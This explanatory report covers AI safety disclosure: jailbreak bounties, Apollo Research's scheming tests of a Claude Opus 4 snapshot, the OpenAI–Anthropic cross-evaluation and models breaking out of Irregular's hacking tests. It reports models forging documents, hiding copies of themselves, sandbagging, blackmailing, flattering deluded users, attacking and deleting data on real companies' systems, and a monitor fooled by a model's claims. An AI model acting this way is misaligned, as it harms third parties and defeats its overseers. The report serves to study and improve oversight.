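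Strict terms can also push finders elsewhere. Some already publish their jailbreaks on X because they don't want to sign the terms, and Anthropic has warned that a finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate channels that pay well.

But opening the channels to everyone would bring in more bad reports. Curl, a widely used open-source project, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a surge of unreliable reports, many of them AI-generated, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that large companies have the same complaint. Genuine reports can overwhelm a programme too. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, stopped its payouts in 2026. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty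 Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne explained that AI was helping people find flaws faster than open-source projects could repair them.

Some companies have responded by asking for better evidence. Google now wants short reports that contain little more than a way to reproduce the bug, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. OpenAI adds 15% to a security bounty for a reproducible demonstration. Asking for reproducible evidence works less well for jailbreaks, because anyone can replay a prompt but it may take an expert, such as a chemist, to tell whether the model's answer would work.

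OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem by setting the questions themselves. In the GPT-5.5 programme, a winning prompt had to make the model answer five biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. Since OpenAI chose the questions, it could prepare to judge the answers. But a researcher whose jailbreak produces something dangerous on another subject may win nothing and have nowhere else to report it.

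### Who judges how serious a jailbreak is

Developers also decide how serious a reported jailbreak is, often by unpublished criteria. Anthropic pays for biological jailbreaks according to an internal scale and its "sole criteria and discretion". Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts at most of these companies, finds that they dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do this kind of research and would benefit from better terms, but the bounties' published terms support their claims about secrecy and grading.

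The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how far such judgements can differ. Amazon had found a jailbreak that let the model write a "proof of concept", code that demonstrates how an attacker could exploit a software flaw. Moussouris read Amazon's findings and concluded that the prompts supported defensive security work and did not involve mass exploitation, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic tested other models and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the proof of concept. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, so it matters that an outside expert had also played down the danger.

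After the government let the model return, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with other companies. A jailbreak scores points for how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily attackers could discover it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. It would have been serious before anyone else knew of the flaw, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

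This is a sensible way to measure the extra danger from one jailbreak, but it could understate the danger of jailbreaks that work on several developers' models. If each developer compares its model with what attackers can already get from its rivals, all of them might rate a shared weakness as minor. The scale is still better than private criteria, because outsiders can at least dispute a published score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and let independent experts hear appeals.

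Sometimes people who report a flaw never learn whether anyone has assessed it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak in a model built by xAI, which had asked researchers to email problems with its models to a safety address. He sent screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google's users can mark an answer as unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement and no space to explain how a jailbreak works.

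Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of this silence, since a record that a company knew of a danger could help an injured person prove negligence. They cite legal scholars who have warned of this incentive, but offer no direct evidence that it influenced xAI. A neglected inbox would explain the silence just as well, and xAI's staff may have read the report and fixed the flaw without telling him.

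Barton-Cooper reported a jailbreak to xAI. About ten months later he said publicly that he had reported it, but he did not reveal the method. He had no duty to report it, and the usual terms of service give researchers a reason to keep quiet. xAI had invited such reports but probably had no legal duty to answer him.

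## Findings before release: Apollo Research on Claude Opus 4, and the OpenAI–Anthropic exchange

Unlike researchers who find jailbreaks in a released product, evaluators hired by the developer can test a model early enough to influence its release, but the developer usually decides how much the public learns. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card that quoted advice from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, against deploying an early version. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic published their findings on each other's models, which customers were already using.

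### Apollo's advice

Apollo Research tests models for *scheming*, in which a model secretly works against the people who are supposed to control it. Anthropic hired Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment, according to its *System Card* (2025). It gave Apollo an early *snapshot* of Claude Opus 4, a copy saved partway through training.

Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* describes the tests, which placed the model in invented workplaces where scheming would help it reach a goal. In the "Strong Goal Nudge" version, the instructions gave the model a goal, such as spreading renewable energy, and added that nothing else mattered. In the "No Nudge" version, they gave only the goal. One test checked whether the model would answer questions badly on purpose to stop its developers from removing some of its abilities. That test also had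 a version with no goal.

In the most extreme transcript, the model worked for a fictional company called AgriLife Industries. To hold the company to an animal welfare strategy, it wrote a "legally binding" commitment with fake signatures from regulators and shareholders, drafted a press release, hid copies of itself and wrote scripts to restore its settings after its removal. It scheduled the scripts incorrectly, so the plan would probably have failed even in the simulation.

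Apollo told Anthropic that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. Although Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe, it advised against "deploying this model either internally or externally". The advice about internal use matters because a developer's staff can use a model for months before outsiders know it exists.

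Apollo Research has since explained its advice. With the strong nudge, the snapshot schemed much more than any model Apollo had tested by then. Without the nudge, it still schemed at least occasionally in almost every test, and some transcripts looked more harmful than anything Apollo had seen before. But Apollo did not know how Anthropic had trained the model, or which safety level and safeguards the company would apply. Apollo remains unsure whether its advice was too cautious.

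Apollo now calls the advice a "soft recommendation" and says that people sometimes misunderstood it. It would have preferred to write that ordinary users were likely to meet some deception, and that Anthropic should find the cause and do more safety training before deployment. That would have been more useful, because the developer would have known what to fix. Anthropic already had the information Apollo lacked, so this case counts against the Frontier Model Forum's view that assessors should receive only the minimum their task requires.

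### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic accepted most of the findings and said it had seen similar behaviour itself. It attributed the behaviour mainly to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful *system prompts*, the instructions that a developer or business customer places before a conversation. It also pointed out that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that company names like "SocialMedia Co." made the scenarios look artificial. But it called the increase in scheming since its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, "highly concerning".

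While investigating the problem with system prompts, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only set of fine-tuning data that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the data and made several other changes to the training. Early versions of the model would try to buy weapons-grade nuclear material on a simulated black market when instructed to, and Anthropic reported that the final model very rarely did such things. But the final model still usually continued an escape from Anthropic's servers if it believed it had already begun one. Anthropic had added countermeasures against this only very late in training, and relied on its security to stop a real attempt.

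Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without Apollo's test results for the final version. It wrote that, judging by similar scenarios it had run itself, the final model's behaviour was "roughly in line with other deployed models".

Apollo Research later tested the released model and, with Anthropic's permission, published a comparison. Without the nudge, the released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot, but still more often than any Claude Sonnet model. With the strong nudge, its rate did not differ significantly from the snapshot's.

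Anthropic's statement therefore looks too favourable if it compares the model with Anthropic's own earlier ones. It may hold for other companies' models, since Apollo notes that it had not yet tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when it gave its advice. The results also don't fit Anthropic's explanation well. If the snapshot schemed mostly because it obeyed system prompts too readily, fixing that should have helped most where the prompt was most forceful, but it made no clear difference there. Perhaps training a model to refuse plainly harmful instructions has little effect when the instruction seems harmless, like promoting renewable energy.

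Some readers criticized Anthropic for not having Apollo retest the final model. A comment quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, called it a strange choice to receive such advice and then not hire Apollo again. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a LessWrong post, argues that when an audit turns up many obvious faults, nobody has time to look for the subtle ones. If so, a second outside assessment would have been nearly as valuable as the first. Apollo's later results support the critics, because a retest before release could have shown that part of the problem remained. But it might not have changed Anthropic's decision, since Apollo itself thought the model too weak to cause a catastrophe.

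The Effective Altruism Forum comment also called companies that neither admit such risks nor take reasonable precautions far worse than Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that critics had recently faulted Google and OpenAI for late or missing model cards. Anthropic's openness led to headlines like Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), which a developer that published nothing would have avoided.

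### Outside results in system cards

Apollo received more space in the card than Anthropic's other outside testers. Anthropic named Apollo, quoted its summary at length and replied to it. The American and British government institutes also tested the model before release, to see whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or act on its own. Anthropic named both institutes and briefly described their work, but gave no results. It also wrote that several unnamed red-teaming partners had found Opus 4 "qualitatively" different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic didn't mention in any of these passages how long the testers had.

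| Outside tester | Named? | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Yes | Its summary and advice, with Anthropic's reply |
| US and UK government institutes | Yes | The subjects they tested |
| Several red-teaming partners | No | A one-sentence general impression |

When the model was released, readers could compare Apollo's conclusions with Anthropic's response, but they had to take Anthropic's word that the final model was better. Apollo's later article let them check that claim against scheming rates and transcripts. Readers learned that the institutes had tested the model, but not whether they had found a serious danger. There may be good reasons for withholding this, since some results about weapons should stay secret. Anthropic also promised the institutes a minimally redacted copy of its capabilities report, so governments were to learn more than the public.

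Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust also received that report, which combined every snapshot's scores on tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons. It is unclear whether Apollo's advice, which was about the model's tendency to deceive, reached the directors. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safeguards the model required.

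Developers still write the conclusions of system cards themselves. Anthropic concludes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model does not advance the frontier of capabilities beyond the company's most capable model. To judge a conclusion like this, a reader needs to know who else examined the model, which version they had and for how long, and whether the card quotes or paraphrases them.

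In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised third-party evaluators permanent access equal to that of employees, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). An evaluator with such access could have tested later snapshots of Opus 4 as they appeared and learned how Anthropic trained the model. What an evaluator may publish would still depend on the contract.

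### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. Each used a public API and switched off some of the external filters that would have blocked the tests. To avoid serious misunderstandings, they exchanged results before publishing on 27 August. It is unclear whether either could insist on cuts to the other's report.

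Anthropic tested four OpenAI models: GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer directly, and o3 and o4-mini, which reason privately before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report Anthropic's main results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, and OpenAI (2025) reports its own.

| Test | Tester | Set-up | Result |
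|---|---|---|---|
| Help with misuse | Anthropic | About 1,000 simulated conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily than the Claude models; o3 was about as cautious as Sonnet 4 |
| Needless refusals | Anthropic | The same conversations | About 4% for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
| Blackmail | Anthropic | A fictional office, adapted for reasoning models | 9% of samples for o3, 1% for o4-mini |
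| Factual accuracy | OpenAI | Questions to answer without web access | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more errors |
| Jailbreaks | OpenAI | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations | Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors |
| Scheming | OpenAI | 13 scenarios, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; little difference between the companies |

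The findings about misuse were the most serious. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help to simulated users who wanted to make bombs, plan attacks on sporting events or buy nuclear material. If the system prompt encouraged the model to cooperate, a direct request was usually enough. Bowman and colleagues note that filters outside the model might have stopped some of this in practice. They also found that every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, a model first suggested that a deluded user seek help but later encouraged the delusion.

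Both companies warned against reading the results as a ranking. Anthropic had built its software around Claude, and OpenAI's models often worked poorly with it. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts. A Claude model also did the grading, although it usually could not see which model it was grading. The scores also depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts.

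OpenAI's tests had a different bias, because its staff had developed most of the scheming scenarios, with Apollo's help, by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. The automatic grader for jailbreaks accepted blunt refusals but often wrongly failed answers that steered the user towards something harmless, and Claude gave such answers more often. Both companies say they designed the scenarios to be difficult, so the percentages do not predict how often customers would see the same behaviour.

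### What a rival can find, and what it may keep back

Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4 to be helpful without the usual refusals, then used it to play the user in thousands of conversations with OpenAI's models. Most hired evaluators lack such a model, and a commercial model used for the same job may refuse to write the attacks.

Rivals also know which faults to look for, because they have made similar mistakes. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had seen its own unfinished model shop for nuclear material and fentanyl on a simulated black market. It then found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with requests for the same things. A hired evaluator could have thought of that test too, but Anthropic had a good reason to try it because it had just repaired the fault in its own model. Anthropic could also run every test on its own models for comparison.

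Both companies tested models already on sale, unlike many hired evaluators, so their findings could not delay a launch. Anthropic could not read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models and had to leave out tests that depended on it. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning, and found that it often lacked open statements of a plan to lie even when Opus 4 was deceiving, while o3's reasoning typically included them when it planned to lie. This made Opus 4 harder to monitor.

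A company that evaluates a rival's models has several reasons to keep its findings to itself. Its own models may share the flaw, and its best tests may reveal how it trains and monitors those models. It could also hold back a competitor's weakness for its sales staff to use. When both companies publish on the same day, each has some reason to be gentle, because harsh treatment may invite the same in return.

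Some evidence suggests that the companies were fair to each other. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as or better than its own models, and OpenAI reviewed many of its grader's decisions by hand and corrected its verdict in Claude's favour. But outsiders know only the results the two companies chose to publish.

The timing also suited both companies. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August and could present it as improving on several weaknesses Anthropic had found. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 resisted misuse much better than Opus 4. But businesses that had built products on GPT-4.1 waited nearly two months after the tests ended to read that the model would help with attacks.

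Bowman and colleagues expect exchanges of this kind to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. They think publishing the tests will reach more people, and Anthropic has released several. OpenAI also wants more standard software for such tests, and suggests that government institutes are well placed to help.

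### The agreement among developers

Developers can also tell each other about findings without publishing them. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (Frontier Model Forum, March 2025) reports that all the Forum's members had signed an agreement to make this easier. In June 2026 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Forum director's testimony to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). SpaceXAI is not on the list.

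The agreement lets members share three kinds of information: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate a model, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including better filters, new tests and safety training, so a company that learns of a rival's jailbreak can train its own model to resist it.

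The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum mentions nothing that a member must share. If Anthropic discovered that a rival's model explains how to weaponize anthrax, the agreement would let it tell the rival and the other four members, or say nothing. Apollo could not receive the warning through this channel because only members take part. The Forum's categories also leave out much of what the 2025 exchange uncovered. For example, encouraging a user's delusions is not a large-scale threat to public safety of the kind the agreement covers.

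The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures. The Forum had also used the information-sharing agreement to prepare guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. In May it added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. Neither document contains a count or a detailed example, so outsiders can't judge whether the agreement matters.

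The Frontier Model Forum says companies may also hold back because they fear penalties from regulators or are unsure what the law lets them share. It therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reports, and warns governments not to let voluntary sharing trigger a compulsory report. Otherwise companies might stop telling each other about near misses and early warning signs.

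The danger is that six competitors might all know of a serious flaw while no regulator did. The Forum says companies should still report any incident that meets a legal threshold, but it wants those thresholds to be narrow. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by contrast, argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents or that anyone independent investigates them. Governments could meet both concerns by protecting companies from penalties for what they share and giving a regulator access to the most serious findings.

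The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member developers and is exploring what it could share with governments. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that these three Forum members hope to launch a separate standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. ETV Bharat, relaying the report, adds that the body would help developers test models before release and might run its own tests. Meta rejects industry-wide coordination and argues that each company should answer for the safety of its own products.

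In the Apollo case, the evaluator and Anthropic both held the finding. Dates in a transcript suggest that Apollo was testing in late April 2025, so the public probably read its advice within a month or so. Anthropic's policy committed it to publish summaries of its test results, but probably nothing obliged it to publish an outsider's advice. In the exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic shared their findings with each other first, then published them nearly two months after the tests ended. They had agreed to do this, and no general duty required either company to look for flaws in a rival's models or to report them.

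## The test breaches at Irregular, 2026

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real companies' systems from test environments built by Irregular, an Israeli firm. All four developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement lets members warn each other of dangers. But as far as is known, OpenAI, Meta and Google learned of the break-ins from Irregular, which had not noticed them until Anthropic contacted it.

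### How the models reached real companies

Irregular, which Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded in 2023, measures how well unreleased models can hack. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* puts its staff at about 35 and cites CNBC's view that very few organisations can do this work. Developers therefore have few alternatives, and a mistake at Irregular can affect several of them at once.

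The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model must break into another machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one that measured whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular runs thousands of simulations or more before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. The developers switch off some safeguards for these tests to learn what the model itself can do.

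The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but the machines could reach the internet. Irregular had also given the imaginary company a name that matched a real web address. In a few runs, a model went online, found the real company and attacked it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the company with the matching name and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security firm's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into a company unrelated to its exercise. Anthropic added in September that Opus 4.7 had also deleted records. The July post had described the Opus 4.7 incident as the most serious of the three but had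 not mentioned any deletion.

Anthropic blamed the open connection on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. This is plausible, because Irregular sometimes deliberately leaves internet access on to make a test realistic. Irregular could check the network, and Anthropic knew what it had told the model in its prompt. Either could have found the mismatch between the network and the prompt by asking the other before the first run.

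### Who told whom

| Date (2026) | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | Apparently nobody |
| From April | Three other Claude models do the same | Apparently nobody |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | Apparently nobody |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' attack on Hugging Face, a separate incident | The public |
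| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review its transcripts and stops all its cyber tests | Anthropic |
| 24 July | Anthropic finds three incidents | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic contacts Irregular and the three affected organisations | Irregular and two of the organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Late July | Irregular tells Meta and Google | Meta and Google |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its three incidents and names Irregular | The public |
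| 4 August | OpenAI publishes | The public |
| 5 or 6 August | Meta confirms an incident | The public |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident | Anthropic |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its own account | The public |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident | The public |
| 18 September | Google confirms its May incidents | The public |

Accounts differ on who first found and reported the incidents. OpenAI (2026) credited its testing partners with identifying them, and Irregular wrote that it had identified the problem in its own review. Constantin (2026) writes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told all four developers. That can't be true of Anthropic, which found its incidents three days before it told Irregular. According to Globes, Irregular has acknowledged that Anthropic discovered the problem first. Meta said it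 had learned of its incident from Irregular. Most likely, Anthropic told Irregular what to look for, and Irregular then found the other developers' incidents in its own logs and told them.

Some reports also confuse the breaches at Irregular with the attack on Hugging Face. Frenkel's New York Times article, *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, places the attack among Irregular's tests. OpenAI says the incidents were separate, and The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* also describes them as separate. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment, whereas Irregular's environment was open by mistake.

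Meta said that its model had broken into a real company whose website had the same name as the fictitious target, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It promised "a full retrospective" once it had the facts. The AI Incident Database dates Meta's announcement to 5 August, while The Next Web (2026) dates it to 6 August.

Irregular's post of 14 August gave outsiders the wrong idea of how many developers were involved. In it, Irregular said it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers", but Google, which it had notified in late July, did not comment for another five weeks. Anyone who took the statement at face value would have concluded that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. Elsewhere, the post says only that "some of the relevant parties" had been given time to finish their own disclosures.

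About a week earlier, The Record had asked Irregular whether the problem had affected any other clients. Irregular replied that it was still investigating and could not go into details. Irregular may well have owed Google confidentiality. It was fair to protect that confidentiality by declining to answer, but not by saying that "all" the relevant customers had spoken.

Irregular also says in the post that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may have meant only the scenario with the unlucky company name, the one it discusses in detail. But if the open connection affected several scenarios, a client that checked only that one could have missed a break-in.

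Irregular never said how many incidents there were. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that incidents with a common cause are still separate incidents. He also complains that Irregular's post gives no dates and that nothing in it is "falsifiable by an outside reader".

### How Anthropic searched its transcripts

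OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had ever reached the internet from a supposedly closed test. Anthropic started the search two days after the disclosure. It picked out 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have gone online, and by the next day it had found six that led to break-ins. Some of the evidence had existed since April.

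This first search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and had a great many records, so it relied on an *agentic search*, in which an AI agent decides where to look.

Anthropic came across records of a fourth incident in August, while it was assembling material for METR, the outside evaluator that was going to review the incidents. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task, found no way to do so, and then broken into outside systems.

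A request for all the relevant records can turn up things nobody thought to ask about, because whoever assembles them has to work out what exists. METR therefore did not need to suspect anything about January for this to happen. Anthropic had also had longer to look by then, so METR's involvement may be only part of the explanation.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. These included many tests unrelated to hacking, as well as records from *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

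That result is reassuring but not conclusive. Finding four incidents again is a useful check, but Anthropic already knew about all four. Using Claude as the reviewer also carries a risk, which appeared when Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated as true the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

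A later discovery also suggests that the search had gaps. In October Anthropic disclosed some less serious incidents, including one in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip about a murder, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that the tip, sent on 18 July, went undetected for 72 days. Anthropic had published the results of its wider search nearly three weeks before the tip was discovered in late September, so either the search did not cover that run or Claude did not recognise the problem.

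METR's investigation could provide an independent check. Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says the agreement initially runs for eight weeks and the two sides can extend it. METR does not seem to have published its findings yet. Its 5 November report on Anthropic covers how far AI speeds up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from the investigation of the break-ins.

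### Records that nobody had read

Irregular's main defence is that the break-ins were hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Software that looks for suspicious behaviour helps little, because a model in a hacking test is supposed to behave suspiciously. In Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*, Nevo, the firm's technology chief, said that models sometimes went wrong only very late in a run.

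Anthropic's figures support this. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic has since admitted that it generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts afterward. It has not said how large the sample was, but a random tenth of the runs would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and a random hundredth about a 6% chance.

Both companies could have looked for signs of an attack without reading every transcript, by checking whether the machines had contacted any address outside the practice network. In a closed test, there should have been none. Anthropic concedes that more careful checks of the network logs, or of the connection itself, could have revealed the problem sooner. Justin Elze, technology chief at the security consultancy TrustedSec, told The Record that Irregular should have solved the monitoring problem before it offered its services.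 In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy similarly called the open connection a matter of "basic control measures".

The delay probably mattered a lot. If either company had noticed the January break-in within a few weeks, they could have closed the connection before the incidents in April and May. That would have protected the companies that Claude attacked and those that other developers' models attacked. Irregular says that models from several of its customers targeted the same real web address, so one business may have suffered repeated attacks.

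Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular seems to have known about the break-ins before July, so only a duty to look at their own records would have helped. OpenAI, Meta and Google may not have had transcripts as complete as Anthropic's, but they could have asked Irregular to search its logs. OpenAI had a particular reason to ask, since it had just dealt with the attack on Hugging Face.

Other evaluators have since examined their own tests. METR (2026) reported in late August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of models hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed account.

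### Why Google did not publish

According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google learned of its incidents at the end of July and confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal reported them on 18 September. In one run, Gemini guessed a password and got into the real company that shared the fictional target's name. In two others, it searched for that name online, found other companies' login details in public repositories, and used them.

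Google did not think the hacks warranted public disclosure because they had not harmed the companies, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. It also did not count them as misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, because Gemini had stopped each time after realising that the systems were real. The model was not Google's latest. Heather Adkins, a vice-president for security engineering at Google, said her team had made sure the three companies knew about the hacks. Google also notified authorities, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, though it isn't clear which ones or when.

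Google's position has some merit. The three companies had the most urgent need to know, and Google says they were informed. Anthropic had already told the public about the fault at Irregular, and Irregular had repaired it, so a further announcement in August would not have closed any security hole.

The claim that nobody suffered harm is hard to check because Google has not named the companies. Even if Gemini took nothing, a company that learns of a break-in has to change its passwords and find out what the intruder saw. Google also had a reason to judge the damage to be small, because its own model had caused it.

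Anthropic's later work also weakens Google's argument that stopping showed Gemini was not misaligned. Anthropic's research model stopped too, and in July the company cited this as a reason for "cautious optimism". When Anthropic later reran the model from different points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic concluded that the original stop may have been luck. Gemini stopped in all three of its runs, which is better evidence than a single run, but Google has not published the transcripts or said whether it repeated the test.

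Anthropic also changed its explanation of its models' behaviour. In July it wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. It withdrew that claim in September. When it edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the real internet easier to recognise, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness. Outsiders could follow this change because Anthropic had published the incidents and some of its evidence. Google's judgement that Gemini was not misaligned can't be tested in the same way.

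Critics think developers should not make such decisions alone. In the TechRadar column, an executive at the security company Mitiga complains that Google took about four months to confirm the breach. That counts from May, when Google apparently did not know about it, and a fairer figure is seven weeks. LawAI argues for mandatory reporting of serious incidents because companies may be reluctant to disclose them and governments know much less about the technology than its developers do. METR wants developers to log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigation in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

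Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons for publishing that applied equally to Google. Anthropic wanted to encourage other developers to search their own records, and thought the field needed to discuss how to test powerful models safely. It also praised OpenAI for disclosing the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said such incidents showed a need for shared standards among developers and testers. Google's account would have been useful for both purposes. Constantin argues that if four developers lost control of four models, the story is about what AI can do, but if a single environment was faulty, it is about managing a supplier. Readers could not fully judge which explanation was right while one of the four developers kept quiet.

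Both companies had self-interested reasons to publish. Anthropic pointed out in its post that it had found the incidents itself and that Claude, unlike OpenAI's models, had not needed to break out of anything. OpenAI published five days after Anthropic had named Irregular, when journalists were likely to ask about Irregular's other clients. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, OpenAI chose not to disclose another incident, in which its agents hijacked a German-language wiki, until Reuters made it public.

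### New rules for testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. It has since resumed them, and now asks every organisation to accept the practices listed in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) before testing such a model with reduced safeguards against hacking.

By default, a test should run in an isolated environment connected only to the model, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. The tester should first have the model try to break out, under close human supervision, and should confirm that the exercise has a solution, because models that can't reach their target tend to look for another one. The prompt should list the systems the model may attack and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which the model may take as evidence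 that any website it reaches is fake. Software should monitor each run, alert a person if the model goes beyond its permitted targets, and end the exercise.

These practices address most of what went wrong at Irregular. Checking the connection would probably have prevented the break-ins, and live monitoring would have given the companies a second chance to stop them. Anthropic says it follows the same practices.

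The published list sets no deadline for a tester to tell Anthropic about a break-in, and it does not specify whether the tester must tell anyone else. It requires monitoring software to alert a person, but that person may work for the tester. If the software failed and an engineer found an intrusion in an old log three months later, the list would not require the tester to tell Anthropic that day. It also does not require testers to search old logs when they discover a faulty setting. Anthropic's contracts may cover these points, but they are not public.

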